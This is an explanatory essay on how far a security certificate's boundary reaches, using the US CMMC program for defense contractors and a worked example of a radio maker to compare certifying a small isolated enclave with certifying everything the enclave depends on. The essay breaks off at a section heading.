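# The boundary of a security certificate and intrusions through systems outside it

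## What a security certificate covers, and why it has a boundary

A security certificate records that an assessor examined a set of computer systems and found that they met a published standard. Governments ask suppliers for one before handing over sensitive data, and companies show them to customers. The formal finding behind the certificate is usually called accreditation, and it is made by an authority or an assessor the authority has approved. It covers only the system that the company declared for assessment, as it stood when the assessor examined it, even though people say in conversation that "the company is certified". Most companies also run email, development servers, test machines and office networks, which the assessor may never have examined.

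An intruder who wants data in the assessed system can start in any of the company's other systems. A certificate's usefulness therefore depends a good deal on where the company drew the boundary around the assessed system and how well that boundary stops intruders. The US program for defense contractors is useful for studying this problem because its written rules define the boundary and apply to tens of thousands of companies.

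### The declared system

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the program through which the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, checks whether contractors protect the unclassified information it shares with them. Most of the argument over boundaries concerns controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is, according to the department's page about the program, government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. Technical drawings of a weapon part are a typical example. The label replaced older markings such as "for official use only", according to CSIAC's *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*, a background article from a Defense Department information center. The security standard for CUI on contractors' systems is NIST SP 800-171, from the National Institute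 of Standards and Technology. CMMC uses Revision 2, which has 110 requirements on matters such as access control, staff training and incident response.

A CMMC status belongs to an information system. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the program's *Acronyms and definitions* describes an applicant as an entity seeking assessment "for a given information system". Under the contract rule in the Federal Register (2025), each assessment receives a ten-character identifier, which a government database shows for each contractor information system. A contractor with three separately assessed systems would have three identifiers, and could have a fourth system in the same building with none.

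The set of assets that an assessment covers is its scope, or boundary. An asset can be a laptop, a cloud service or a person. The rule sorts assets into several categories, but the basic test for excluding one is whether it can process, store or transmit CUI. If physical or logical separation prevents that, the asset is out of scope, unless it helps to protect the systems inside. Logical separation uses software or network devices such as firewalls to keep physically connected systems apart. The test is based on where data can go. It does not cover whether an intruder could use an outside asset to reach the systems inside, which is the subject of much of the disagreement about boundaries.

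Companies often respond to these rules by building an enclave, a part of their systems separated from the rest to hold the sensitive data under one set of controls. The CMMC rule does not define the term. An imaginary machine shop with 200 employees, 15 of whom work from Navy drawings, could bring all 200 people's laptops, mail and file servers into scope. Or it could give the 15 separate machines and accounts, keep the drawings there, and declare only those systems in scope. Either choice could lead to a Level 2 status against the same 110 requirements.

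A certificate needs a boundary because an assessor can test a requirement about access only against named machines and accounts. The government is also concerned with its own information, so the duty to protect applies wherever that information is held. Cost is another reason for a boundary. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, reports Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 per certification if it needs an outside assessment, and about $388,600 if it may assess itself. The agency welcomed the program's suspension, so its estimates may be high. Still, if the two groups of firms are comparable, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor. Much of that cost, such as software licenses, presumably rises with the number of people and machines in scope, which gives companies a strong reason to keep the scope small.

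### How an assessment runs

The company first declares the scope, then writes a system security plan, which describes the system and explains how the company meets each requirement. The assessor checks the requirements one at a time. Each requirement is broken down into determination statements, and the company meets it only if it satisfies every statement that applies. At Level 2, a company that falls short on certain requirements can still receive a conditional status, but it must list the gaps in a plan of action and close them within 180 days. The resulting status lasts three years, as long as a senior company official affirms each year that the company still complies.

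The level determines who does the assessment. The table shows the rule as the department wrote it and what has changed since July 2026.

| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Assessor under the rule | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information (ordinary non-public contract material) | 15 | The company, every year | No change |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 | The company or an approved private assessor, depending on the contract | The company |
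| 3 | CUI that calls for stronger protection | 24 more, from NIST SP 800-172 | Government assessors | Agencies remove the requirement from contracts |

Government staff can also check a contractor against NIST SP 800-171 directly. In the most thorough version, which the eCFR definitions call a High Assessment, they review the contractor's own assessment and its documents, discuss open points with the contractor, and verify that it has implemented the requirements as its system security plan describes. So even this check uses the contractor's own description of its system as a reference, though an assessor can challenge that description.

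A certificate also has a limit in time. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, described compliance as "a point-in-time check" at a conference in September. Davies wants continuous checking that keeps pace with the threat. That would address systems that decay after their assessment but would do little about systems that nobody assessed.

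### How intruders move between systems

Intruders often first break into a machine other than the one they want. The CMMC rule's definition of an "advanced persistent threat", a skilled and well-funded adversary, includes "establishing and extending footholds" in an organization's systems. Security specialists call extending a foothold lateral movement, and it can rely on ordinary features of those systems. A stolen password works wherever its owner reused it, and on every system that trusts the same login service. A session token, which a browser stores so that the user need not log in again, lets anyone who copies it skip the password and often the second login step. Companies also give applications standing permissions. If a calendar add-on can read everyone's mail, an intruder who takes over the add-on can read it too. An administrator's office laptop is more valuable to an intruder because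 it may have access to dozens of servers, including protected ones. Software updates carry new code into systems that accept almost nothing else from outside, so an intruder who corrupts an update at its source can have the victim's own staff install it. In many of these cases, the intruder crosses the boundary over a connection the company set up on purpose, and a firewall that permits the connection will let the intruder through.

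The same thing happens between companies. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes state-sponsored attempts to compromise contractors through phishing and misconfigured software. It adds that small suppliers may connect to larger defense networks, so a weakness at one firm can create risk along the supply chain.

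### Where CMMC stands

CMMC grew out of distrust of self-reporting. According to CSIS, the government relied mostly on contractors to report their own compliance for eight years, and when the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were violating the NIST standards. The sample was small, but bad luck is unlikely to explain that result. The department had launched a first version of CMMC in 2020 and a simplified one in November 2021. The rule that established the program, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), appeared on October 15, 2024.

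Phase I began on November 10, 2025, and put self-assessment requirements into new contracts. Phase II was to follow a year later and would have required a private assessor's certification to win many contracts that involve CUI. The department estimated that about 76,000 businesses would need private assessments, at $104,670 to $117,768 each, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), published that March, the congressional watchdog GAO urged the department to address external factors that could impede the rollout.

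On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase II. In a memo, it said that compliance costs, a shortage of assessors and complicated timelines were driving small firms out of defense work. Davies cites "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens" in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, an official news item. A second memo told agencies to remove private and government certification requirements from open solicitations, and from existing contracts when they next modified them. On September 3, the department's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, made the pause binding with a class deviation, an instruction that requires contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from contracts. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* notes that this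 is harder to reverse than a plain suspension.

During the pause, contractors that hold CUI must still meet NIST SP 800-171 under a separate contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, and must still assess themselves. Pillsbury warns that failure to comply can lead to contract termination or liability for false claims. The department also keeps the option of selected government-led assessments. Another law firm, McGuireWoods, interprets the official signals as pointing to reform of the program, not its abolition, in *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). For most contractors, though, the pause means in practice that the company both sets the boundary and assesses the security inside it.

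The replacement for Phase II is undecided. The department gave a task force 60 days to review the program. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026), the task force drew on several of the department's directorates, the Small Business Administration and the White House, and Davies promised to publish its report. Davies later said that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half favored a pause and some reform. Private assessors asked how anyone would now prove that contractors follow the rules.

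In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on short- and medium-term steps the task force had outlined. According to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that outlet's reporting by the security vendor Hive Systems, the steps include clearer explanations of which systems need protection, better marking of CUI, a move to Revision 3 of the NIST standard and a possible narrower restart of Phase II. These were options, not approved changes, and no decision on them was publicly known by early December 2026.

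Two of the options directly concern the boundary. According to Hive Systems, the department's internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from defense contractors and suppliers, and respondents often mentioned uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Officials in Davies's office acknowledged a similar problem in a post that Harper quotes, saying the department's own "inconsistent" marking of CUI had caused friction. A company that cannot tell which of its files are CUI cannot be sure which of its systems belong in scope. Some companies have probably drawn the boundary wrongly for that reason alone, without trying to game the rules.

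### Two positions on the boundary

One position is that a company should put its sensitive data in a small isolated enclave and certify only that. An assessor can examine a small system thoroughly, the company can afford strict controls on it, and the rest of the business can carry on as before. The opposing position is that the certificate should also cover the systems the enclave depends on: the service that checks its logins, the laptops its administrators use, the servers that build its software, and in principle any other system that can change or control one of those. This wider scope addresses the routes that intruders take, but it can grow to include most of the company, which brings back the expense the enclave was meant to avoid.

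The choice between them depends heavily on whether separation holds in practice. If the enclave for the 15 people in the machine shop shares its login service and administrators with the rest of the company, it is less separate than the network diagram suggests. The choice also depends on whether the things worth protecting are inside the enclave. CMMC concerns data, and Davies has complained that it offers nothing on how to keep a manufacturing line running through an attack. A stopped line at a parts supplier could harm the department more than a leaked drawing.

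People also disagree about what outsiders can see. A customer who reads "CMMC Level 2" on the shop's website cannot tell from those words whether the assessment covered 15 laptops or 200. If customers could see the boundary, a narrow certificate would at least not mislead them, and they could ask about the systems outside it.

The hardest case for the enclave may be a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its most valuable asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A defense contractor can often limit its drawings to a few people and a few machines. At a frontier developer, researchers work with the weights, servers load them to answer customers, and the data, code and staff are spread across many clouds, offices and suppliers. Whether a company could put all of this inside an enclave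 and still do its work is an open question.

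## The case for certifying a small isolated enclave

Supporters of the small enclave can cite NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2. Under it, a company that designates particular machines for CUI may limit the security requirements to them by "isolating the designated system components in a separate CUI security domain". The passage appears in the Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024). The separation can be physical, logical or both, and NIST mentions firewalls and controls on the flow of information as ways to achieve it. NIST allows this so that a company can protect the government's information adequately without raising the security of everything else beyond what its own business needs.

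The permission depends on the enclave actually being isolated, so most of the detailed rules deal with what counts as isolated and with systems that connect to the enclave or help run it but hold no CUI.

### Sorting the company's systems

Before a Level 2 assessment, the company puts each of its assets into one of the five categories in the scoping rule, 32 CFR 170.19(c). The categories determine how much paperwork the company does and how closely an assessor examines each asset.

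| Category | Definition | Company's paperwork | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI asset | Processes, stores or transmits CUI | Entry in the asset inventory, treatment in the system security plan, place on the network diagram | All 110 requirements |
| Security protection asset | Provides security functions to the systems in scope | Same as for a CUI asset | The requirements relevant to what the asset provides |
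| Contractor risk managed asset | Could handle CUI but is not meant to, because of the company's policies and practices; may share a network with CUI assets | Same as for a CUI asset | The security plan, plus a limited check if something raises questions |
| Specialized asset | Can handle CUI, but the company cannot fully secure it (factory controls, test equipment, government-furnished equipment) | Same as for a CUI asset, plus evidence that the company manages the risk under its own policies | The security plan only |
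| Out-of-scope asset | Cannot handle CUI, or stands apart from CUI assets through physical or logical separation; in either case does nothing to protect them | None, but the company must be ready to justify the exclusion | Nothing |

The department reads "process, store or transmit" broadly. Opening or printing a drawing counts as processing it, and a paper copy in a drawer counts as stored CUI. Encrypting a file does not change its status as CUI, according to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

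An accountant's computer on the same network as the engineers' machines might be a contractor risk managed asset if the company forbids staff to put drawings on it. All the security requirements apply to that computer, but if the security plan describes it well enough, the assessor reads the plan and does not check the computer itself. If the plan or some other finding raises doubts, the assessor may make a limited check, which must not materially increase the assessment's length or cost. The assessor can still mark a requirement as unmet based on a limited check.

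In its replies to comments on the program rule, the Department of Defense (2024) said it had "decided to assume some risk" on these assets to lighten the burden of assessment. It does not accept that risk at Level 3, which it expects about one percent of contractors to need. There the same computer counts as a CUI asset, and government assessors check it against all the Level 3 requirements. This suggests that the department treats such machines more lightly at Level 2 to limit costs, not because it considers them harmless. A company that wants a strong enclave should probably keep this category small. It can also build a stricter enclave inside the ordinary one, which the Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 3* (2024) explicitly allows.

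### What counts as separate

Physical separation means that two systems have no wired or wireless connection, so data moves between them only when someone carries it, for instance on a USB drive. Logical separation must stop data transfer without relying on physical disconnection. The Department of Defense lists firewalls as one way to do this, along with virtual local area networks, which use software settings to divide one physical network into several.

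The Department of War does not count encryption alone as separation, because encryption hides data without stopping it from moving. An enclave can still send properly encrypted CUI through the company's ordinary network equipment, and that equipment stays out of scope as long as something else, such as a firewall, keeps the enclave logically separate. A small enclave therefore does not need its own internet connection.

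The scoring rules give this case some support. A company can get a conditional Level 2 status with a few requirements unfinished, but it cannot postpone the requirements to control connections to external systems and to monitor and control traffic at the system's boundaries. The boundary requirement carries the maximum of five points. An enclave with a badly configured boundary should therefore fail its assessment if the assessor finds the problem.

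The provision on virtual desktops probably shrinks the scope most. A virtual desktop is a computer session that runs on a server, while the user's laptop displays the screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. If the company has configured the session so that no CUI passes to the laptop beyond this exchange, the laptop is out of scope. The Department of Defense added this provision to the scoping tables after commenters asked how to treat virtual desktops.

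Under the Department of War's conditions, the server must block copy and paste, file transfers, screenshots and local printing. Only authorized users may log in, from permitted locations, and they must use a second login factor separate from the laptop, such as a hardware token. If the settings let CUI reach the laptop, the laptop becomes a CUI asset. Critics of the enclave object that an intruder who controls the laptop can see and type whatever its user can. The company gets a large saving in return, because it can protect a few servers strictly and leave dozens of laptops as they are.

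Outside service providers complicate the boundary, because few small companies run all their own computers. The treatment depends on what data the provider holds:

- A cloud provider that handles CUI must meet the requirements of FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, at the "Moderate" baseline or an equivalent.
- If a provider that is not a cloud service handles CUI, the assessor examines its services as part of the contractor's own assessment.
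- Any provider that holds only security protection data, such as passwords to the enclave or logs of activity in it, comes into the contractor's assessment as a security protection asset.
- A company that holds neither kind of data does not count as an external service provider. Online payroll and accounting services usually fall here.

A provider can belong to the contractor's own corporate group. The Department of Defense gives the example of a central security operations center that serves several business units. The department excludes firms that need only temporary access, such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to try to break into their systems.

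### A contractor with 200 employees

Suppose a company of 200 people makes radios, mostly for commercial customers. Twenty-five of its engineers design an Army version, and the Army's specifications for it are CUI. The engineers work on virtual desktops that run on three servers in a locked room, behind a firewall.

The three servers are CUI assets, and all 110 requirements apply to them. The firewall is a security protection asset, so the assessor checks it against the requirements relevant to controlling traffic. The 25 engineers are also in scope, so the company has to train and screen them.

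All 200 laptops are out of scope. The firewall blocks 175 of them from reaching the servers, and the engineers' 25 qualify under the virtual-desktop provision. An administrator could change this in a minute by turning on copy and paste between the virtual desktops and the laptops, perhaps to save the engineers from retyping part numbers. The engineers' 25 laptops, which nobody had assessed, would then become CUI assets.

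Company email is harder to classify. Suppose it runs on the company's own server. The server is out of scope if the virtual desktops have no connection to it and the company can show that CUI cannot reach it any other way. If the engineers can open their mail inside the virtual desktop, and only a written policy forbids them to attach specifications, the server could handle CUI but is not meant to. That makes it a contractor risk managed asset, which is inside the boundary but only lightly checked. Once engineers start attaching specifications, it is a CUI asset. A company that rents its email from a cloud provider cannot use the risk managed category, because the Department of Defense reserves it for assets that the contractor owns. Cloud email that carries CUI has to meet the FedRAMP requirements.

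The build server turns programmers' source code into finished software. It is out of scope if it handles only the commercial radios and the firewall keeps it apart from the enclave, but it is a CUI asset if the code it compiles contains the Army's specifications. The answer is less clear if the server produces a design tool that the engineers install on their virtual desktops. A server that does only this holds no CUI and performs no security function, so neither of those criteria brings it into scope. It still counts as physically separate if staff carry the tool across on a USB drive. But if the server pushes the same tool into the enclave over the network, a strict assessor could reasonably say that data is being transferred and the two are not separate.

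In the test lab, signal analyzers loaded with the Army's frequency settings are specialized assets because they are test equipment that the company cannot fully secure. An ordinary computer that stores the test results is a CUI asset because the company could secure it. The department has warned that contractors may not use the specialized category broadly. If the lab tested only commercial radios and had no connection to the enclave, the whole lab would be out of scope. At Level 3, assessors would check the signal analyzers too, although the company could meet some requirements by putting a protective device, such as a proxy, in front of them.

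One login service checks the passwords of all 200 employees, including the engineers when they enter the enclave. The service is a security protection asset, and the assessor tests it against the requirements relevant to logging in. The company could take it out of scope by giving the enclave its own login service, with 25 accounts. A second service would cost more to run, and some engineers would complain about having two passwords.

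The outside IT provider maintains computers across the company, including the enclave's servers. Its technicians never open a specification, but they keep administrator passwords for the enclave on their own systems. Those passwords are security protection data, so the provider's service is assessed as a security protection asset, although the provider needs no certificate of its own. If the technicians connect from their own laptops through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel into the company's systems, the laptops also come into scope, but using a properly restricted virtual desktop keeps them out. If the provider only repaired the other 175 employees' laptops and had no part in running the login service, it would not be an external service provider under the rule.

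If email and the build server stay separate, the final scope is a small fraction of the company: the three servers and their room, the firewall, 25 people, some test equipment, one lab computer, the login service and part of the IT provider's work.

The company also has to keep the scope stable. A significant change to the architecture or the boundary, such as a merger or a network expansion, requires a new assessment. Adding five more engineers to the existing virtual desktops would not, because the change follows the security plan. According to the Department of War, replacing a firewall with a newer one of the same kind is routine, but adding Wi-Fi to a system that had none requires reassessment because the wireless requirements were never tested there. The department leaves cases between these to the senior official who signs the company's annual affirmation and bears the legal risk of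 being wrong. A small enclave makes it easier to keep the scope stable. The radio company could rebuild its commercial sales system without affecting the certificate, provided the rebuilt system stayed separate.

### Small systems and complete checks

The oldest argument for an enclave is that people can fully understand and check a small system. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described the reference monitor, a mechanism that allows or refuses every attempt by a user or program to reach data. Anderson wanted it to be tamperproof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. Size matters because the first two conditions must hold in every case, and a reviewer can establish that only by examining the whole mechanism.

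Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the point more generally in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), still a standard reference on security design. Their principle of economy of mechanism is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. Everyday use does not reveal a mistake that opens an unwanted route to data, because ordinary users do not try improper routes. Finding such a mistake requires inspecting the system piece by piece, which is practical only when there are few pieces.

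A small enclave has far fewer possible connections than a whole company. Among 30 machines there are 435 possible pairs, and among 250 there are 31,125. No assessor examines every pair in either case, but if the radio company's firewall permits six connections into the enclave, two people can ask why each one exists in an afternoon. They could not do that for the whole company. Proposals to keep AI model weights on an isolated network rely on similar reasoning.

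The comparison with a reference monitor is imperfect, however. Anderson was describing one component that a specialist could analyze in full, whereas the enclave runs commercial operating systems whose code neither the company nor the assessor has read. A Level 2 assessor only looks at documents, interviews staff and tests settings. The enclave is small in the sense that it has few users, machines and permitted connections. That should make configuration mistakes, which are common, easier to find, but it does little about flaws in the software.

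The argument also implies that the company should do more than the CMMC rule requires. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least common mechanism, is to minimize the machinery that several users share and all depend on, because each shared part is a possible path between them. The radio company's login service is such a part. It serves 175 people who have no reason to enter the enclave, and an error in it could let one of them in. The rule permits the shared service if it passes the relevant checks, but anyone who accepts the small-system argument should want the company to pay for a separate one.

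### Where the money goes

A small enclave can also cost less to secure. A company with a limited security budget protects the government's data better by spending the money on the systems that hold that data than by spreading it over the sales team's laptops. As a rough illustration, suppose strict controls cost an invented $2,000 per person per year. Covering all 200 employees of the radio company would cost $400,000 a year, while covering only the 25 engineers would cost $50,000, plus the cost of the virtual-desktop servers. The company could spend part of the difference on better monitoring inside the enclave.

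The Department of Defense allows an enclave to inherit requirements from an enterprise network that the company has already had assessed, so one visitor log or training course can serve both. The enclave cannot inherit the enterprise network's certificate, though, and the company must still show that the enclave meets every requirement.

The saving depends on how many people need the data. In a machine shop where eight of the ten employees use CUI drawings, covering everyone at the same invented price costs $20,000, and covering only the eight costs $16,000. The equipment for a separate enclave could easily cost more than the $4,000 difference. The shop might do better keeping the drawings on paper, since the Department of War does not require an outside assessment of companies that handle CUI only in hard copy. It must still protect the paper drawings, and it needs a compliant system before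 it scans any of them. An enclave mostly helps companies with a modest defense business inside a larger commercial one.

The cost of certification is disputed, partly because agencies count different things. The federal small-business agency, SBA (2026), estimated "total compliance costs" that can reach roughly $593,800 with an outside assessor and $388,600 without one. The Department of War excludes the cost of safeguards that contracts already required, reasoning that contractors had to provide them anyway. The estimates differ even for the outside assessment, which the Department put at $104,670 to $117,768, while the gap between the SBA's two figures is about $205,200.

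CSIS separates three costs for small contractors: the assessment, the preparation of evidence for it, and the repair of weaknesses that they should already have fixed. The repair costs somewhat weaken the case for the enclave, because a company that avoids them by leaving old, unpatched servers outside the boundary may also leave an intruder an easy starting point. The savings on assessment and evidence are more clearly real, because a smaller system takes less of an assessor's time and needs fewer documents.

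All of these figures concern a program that already allows enclaves, so none of them is the price of certifying a whole company. Supporters have to infer that a compulsory wide scope would cost more and would drive small suppliers out of defense work. The first inference seems safe for a company like the radio maker, while the second is plausible but less certain. The department gave the loss of small suppliers as a reason for suspending Phase II. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), which announced the suspension, cites the small-business agency's reports in support but does not count the companies that left. Larger firms also complain about the burden. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) went to the department on behalf of small, medium and large companies, which have an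 obvious interest in lighter rules and together delivered over $170 billion in goods and services to the government in fiscal year 2025.

The limited supply of assessors is a firmer reason to keep scopes small. By late 2025 the program had 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors, according to CSIS. If 76,000 businesses needed an outside assessment every three years, as the department had estimated, each organization would have to complete about 275 a year, or about 40 per assessor even if each assessor worked alone. Requiring assessors to examine whole companies would lengthen each job and make the shortage worse. The department could instead excuse companies from the requirement, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program's purpose of verifying security. The department would probably benefit more from having a small system assessed than from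 waiving the assessment of a large one.

### Awkward enclaves and workplaces that are hard to divide

An enclave can fail because employees find it inconvenient and work around it, and the strict controls that look good to an assessor may make this more likely. If the virtual desktop is slow, copy and paste does not work, and a supplier on the phone needs a dimension from a drawing immediately, an engineer may photograph the screen or retype the data into an ordinary email. The CUI is then in a mail system that nobody assessed, and the company is breaking its contract without knowing it.

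Supporters can answer that this is a fault of badly designed enclaves. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated the problem in 1975. They argued that people will routinely apply protection correctly only if it is easy to use, a principle they called psychological acceptability. For the radio company, this would mean fast servers, a mail account inside the enclave, and an approved way to send drawings to suppliers that takes less effort than breaking the rules. The company could also regularly search its ordinary email for text that belongs in the enclave.

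An enclave is a good but incomplete answer, because some CUI arrives from outside. Even a well-designed enclave cannot stop a government engineer from sending an unmarked specification to somebody's everyday address. If the certificate covered the whole company, the specification would at least arrive in a mail system that meets the standard. This seems to be a real advantage of the wider scope, and its size depends on how often such leaks happen. One compromise under the existing rules is to treat company-owned email as a contractor risk managed asset. The company then admits in its security plan that CUI could end up there and has to describe how it protects the mail server, while the assessor's work stays limited.

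Some workplaces are difficult to divide. In a hospital, doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratories and billing staff all need parts of the same patient's record, often within minutes, and the record passes through scanners and bedside devices that the hospital cannot easily modify. An enclave that held the patient records would contain most of the hospital. A narrower one would force staff to switch between systems during treatment, which could harm patients. The specialized category would cover many of the devices, but an assessor at Level 2 would only read the hospital's plan for those devices, not test them.

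The objection is right about patient records. But NIST permits isolation without requiring it, so a defender of enclaves can accept that hospitals should protect those records in some other way. CMMC would apply to a hospital only if it handled federal contract information or CUI for the Defense Department, and the hospital might be able to isolate that work even though it cannot isolate the systems its wards use. For example, six researchers analyzing data for an Army study could probably work on virtual desktops without changes to the clinical systems.

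Universities are somewhere in between, because a single defense project may fit in an enclave but often shares instruments, staff and students with open research. In *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, Cummings (2026) reported that EDUCAUSE, the universities' technology association, had asked the department for more flexible requirements and better access to its compliance experts. The request drew on feedback from members who work on research cybersecurity (EDUCAUSE, 2026). More flexibility might make an enclave easier to run on a campus, but it would not help much where most of the laboratory needs the data, because the enclave would have to include nearly the whole laboratory.

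## The case for certifying everything the enclave depends on

The radio company's build server can stay out of scope under the CMMC rule even though it compiles a design tool that the engineers run inside the enclave. But an intruder who took over the server could add code to the tool, and the engineers would run that code on the machines that hold the specifications.

Cases like this are the main argument for a wider certificate. Some machines that hold no CUI still control machines that do, because they supply those machines' software, passwords or settings. CMMC's security protection category covers only some of these controlling machines, such as the shared login service.

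### Scoping by control

The clean source principle in Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* requires "all security dependencies to be as trustworthy as the object being secured." A security dependency is, roughly, anything that would give an intruder control of the object. If the login service can reset a server administrator's password, the company has to protect the login service at least as well as the server. The object can be less well protected than its dependencies, so a salesperson's laptop can safely depend on a much better protected login service.

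The principle can change where a company needs to spend money. Many companies make administrators connect to other servers through a hardened machine called a jump server. Petri, an IT news site, points out that a jump server relies on the security of the PC used to reach it. If that PC is an ordinary office machine, hardening the jump server achieves less than the company probably expects.

In *Establish a privileged access strategy*, Microsoft recommends "eliminating entire classes of unauthorized access paths" as well as hardening individual components. It expects attackers to get around an isolated defense through whatever the company left unprotected, so it advises companies to treat administrators' access as one complete system. Microsoft sells products for this purpose, so its advice should be read with some caution, but it also tells customers that a tool for managing privileged accounts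 is not enough by itself.

The payment-card industry has for years taken a similar approach to scoping PCI DSS, its security standard for protecting card numbers. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) is meant to help organizations identify the systems that must "at a minimum" be in scope. One of its categories covers systems that are "connected to or security impacting". According to Northvein's *PCI-DSS* (2017), a blog post about the guidance, this includes a machine on a different network that can connect to the systems holding card data, even if the machine holds none itself.

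An assessor interviewed on the PCI Security Standards Council's blog said that the guidance more firmly places administrators' workstations and IT management systems in scope, and that many organizations had not previously considered them. Some requirements may not apply to a connected system, but the organization has to justify leaving them out. Whether an assessor examines a system is therefore a separate decision from how many requirements the system must meet. A certificate could have a wide scope without applying all 110 CMMC requirements to every laptop.

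The PCI Security Standards Council has since published *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024). According to the Council's *New Information Supplement*, a group of payment-security specialists wrote it using real-world scenarios. Both sets of guidance are advisory and do not replace the standard's requirements.

### Finding the dependencies

A dependency-based scope applies the same reasoning repeatedly:

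1. Start with the systems that hold the data.
2. Add any system that can change the code, settings, credentials or access rights of a system already included.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

In symbols, let S₀ be the systems that hold the data, and let C(S) be all the systems that can change something in S. Each pass gives Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ C(Sₙ), and the procedure ends when Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ. It must end because there are only finitely many systems to add. The order of adding them doesn't affect the result, which is the smallest set that contains S₀ and that no outside system can change.

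At the radio company, the starting set is the three servers, the signal analyzers and the lab computer that stores test results. The first pass adds the firewall and the login service, which control who can reach the servers and log in. It also adds the accounts and laptops of the outside IT provider's technicians, who can change the servers' settings, and the build server, which supplies code. The most debatable addition is the engineers' 25 laptops, which control the engineers' sessions on the servers.

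Suppose 12 programmers write the design tool. The second pass adds their laptops, because the programmers use them to change the source code that the build server compiles. It also adds the service that installs software on all the company's laptops, including the engineers'. If the login service sends password-reset links by email, the pass adds the mail server too, because an intruder who controls the mail server could request a reset and open the link.

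That leaves 163 laptops in sales, accounting and the rest of the company. Most of their users have no control over anything in scope. But suppose the technicians, who also maintain these laptops, log in to them with the same accounts they use for the enclave's servers. An intruder who controls an accountant's laptop could wait for a technician to log in to fix the printer, then use the technician's account to get into the servers. All 163 laptops would therefore be in scope.

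| System | CMMC Level 2 | Dependency-based scope |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, lab computer, signal analyzers | In, though the assessor only reads the plan for the analyzers | In from the start |
| Firewall and login service | In, for the relevant requirements | In |
| Technicians' laptops | In if they connect through a VPN; out if they use a restricted virtual desktop | In either way |
| Build server for the design tool | Out if staff carry the tool across by hand; arguable if it goes over the network | In, because it supplies code |
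| Engineers' 25 laptops | Out | In, because they control the engineers' sessions |
| Programmers' 12 laptops | Out | In, because they can change the tool's source code |
| Service that manages the laptops | Out, if it manages nothing in the enclave | In |
| Mail server | Out, if separate from the enclave | In, if it carries password resets |
| Other 163 laptops | Out | In, if technicians use the same accounts on them and on the servers |

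Certifying everything the enclave depends on would expand the scope from a small fraction of the company to nearly all of it. The CMMC rule could also extend somewhat beyond the enclave, because a system that provides security functions to the login service is arguably protecting something in scope. But that extension would still leave out the build server and the programmers.

The procedure follows only powers that the company has granted, such as an administrator's right to install software, so it can miss a machine that is connected to the firewall but has no powers over it. An intruder might use such a machine to exploit an unknown flaw in the firewall. The card industry's "connected to" test covers more of these machines, but it also includes systems that could do little harm.

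### The laptop that only displays a picture

The two approaches disagree most clearly about the engineers' laptops. CMMC leaves them out of scope because they only display an image from the server. Nothing sensitive should remain on a laptop after the engineer logs off, so a thief who then steals it from a car probably gets no sensitive data.

An intruder who secretly controls the laptop while the engineer is working is in a much better position. The laptop has to draw the image, so malicious software on it can copy the image even if the server blocks the ordinary screenshot function. The software can also record the engineer's password. The separate login token makes the stolen password much less useful later, but it doesn't protect a session that is already open. While the engineer is at lunch, the intruder can send keystrokes and mouse movements that look to the server like the engineer's,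 and use them to open one specification after another and copy each page.

The restrictions slow the theft. At an assumed rate of one page a second, the intruder could copy 10,000 pages in under three hours, which is probably enough for the specifications of a radio. A 100-gigabyte collection of text, at about 3,000 characters a page, would take more than a year. The server could also raise an alarm when an engineer who normally opens five documents a day opens 500. So a virtual desktop gives real protection against bulk copying, but much less against the theft of a small set of valuable documents.

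The clean source principle is stricter. According to Petri, administrators break it when they run a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on an ordinary workstation, because the virtual machine depends on the workstation. Petri recommends making the workstation the secure machine instead and running the ordinary desktop as a virtual machine on it. The radio company could do the same for its engineers, who would then read everyday email in the virtual machine. Microsoft's *Privileged access* lists virtual desktops, jump servers and VPNs as links in a chain, each of which must maintain or improve the security of the whole session.

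Treating these laptops as fully outside the boundary is hard to justify on security grounds, though the savings may still be worth it. A cheaper compromise is to put them in scope for a short list of requirements, such as prompt updates, monitoring and no administrator rights for the engineers. An assessor could check that list across 25 laptops without applying all 110 requirements.

### The cascade problem

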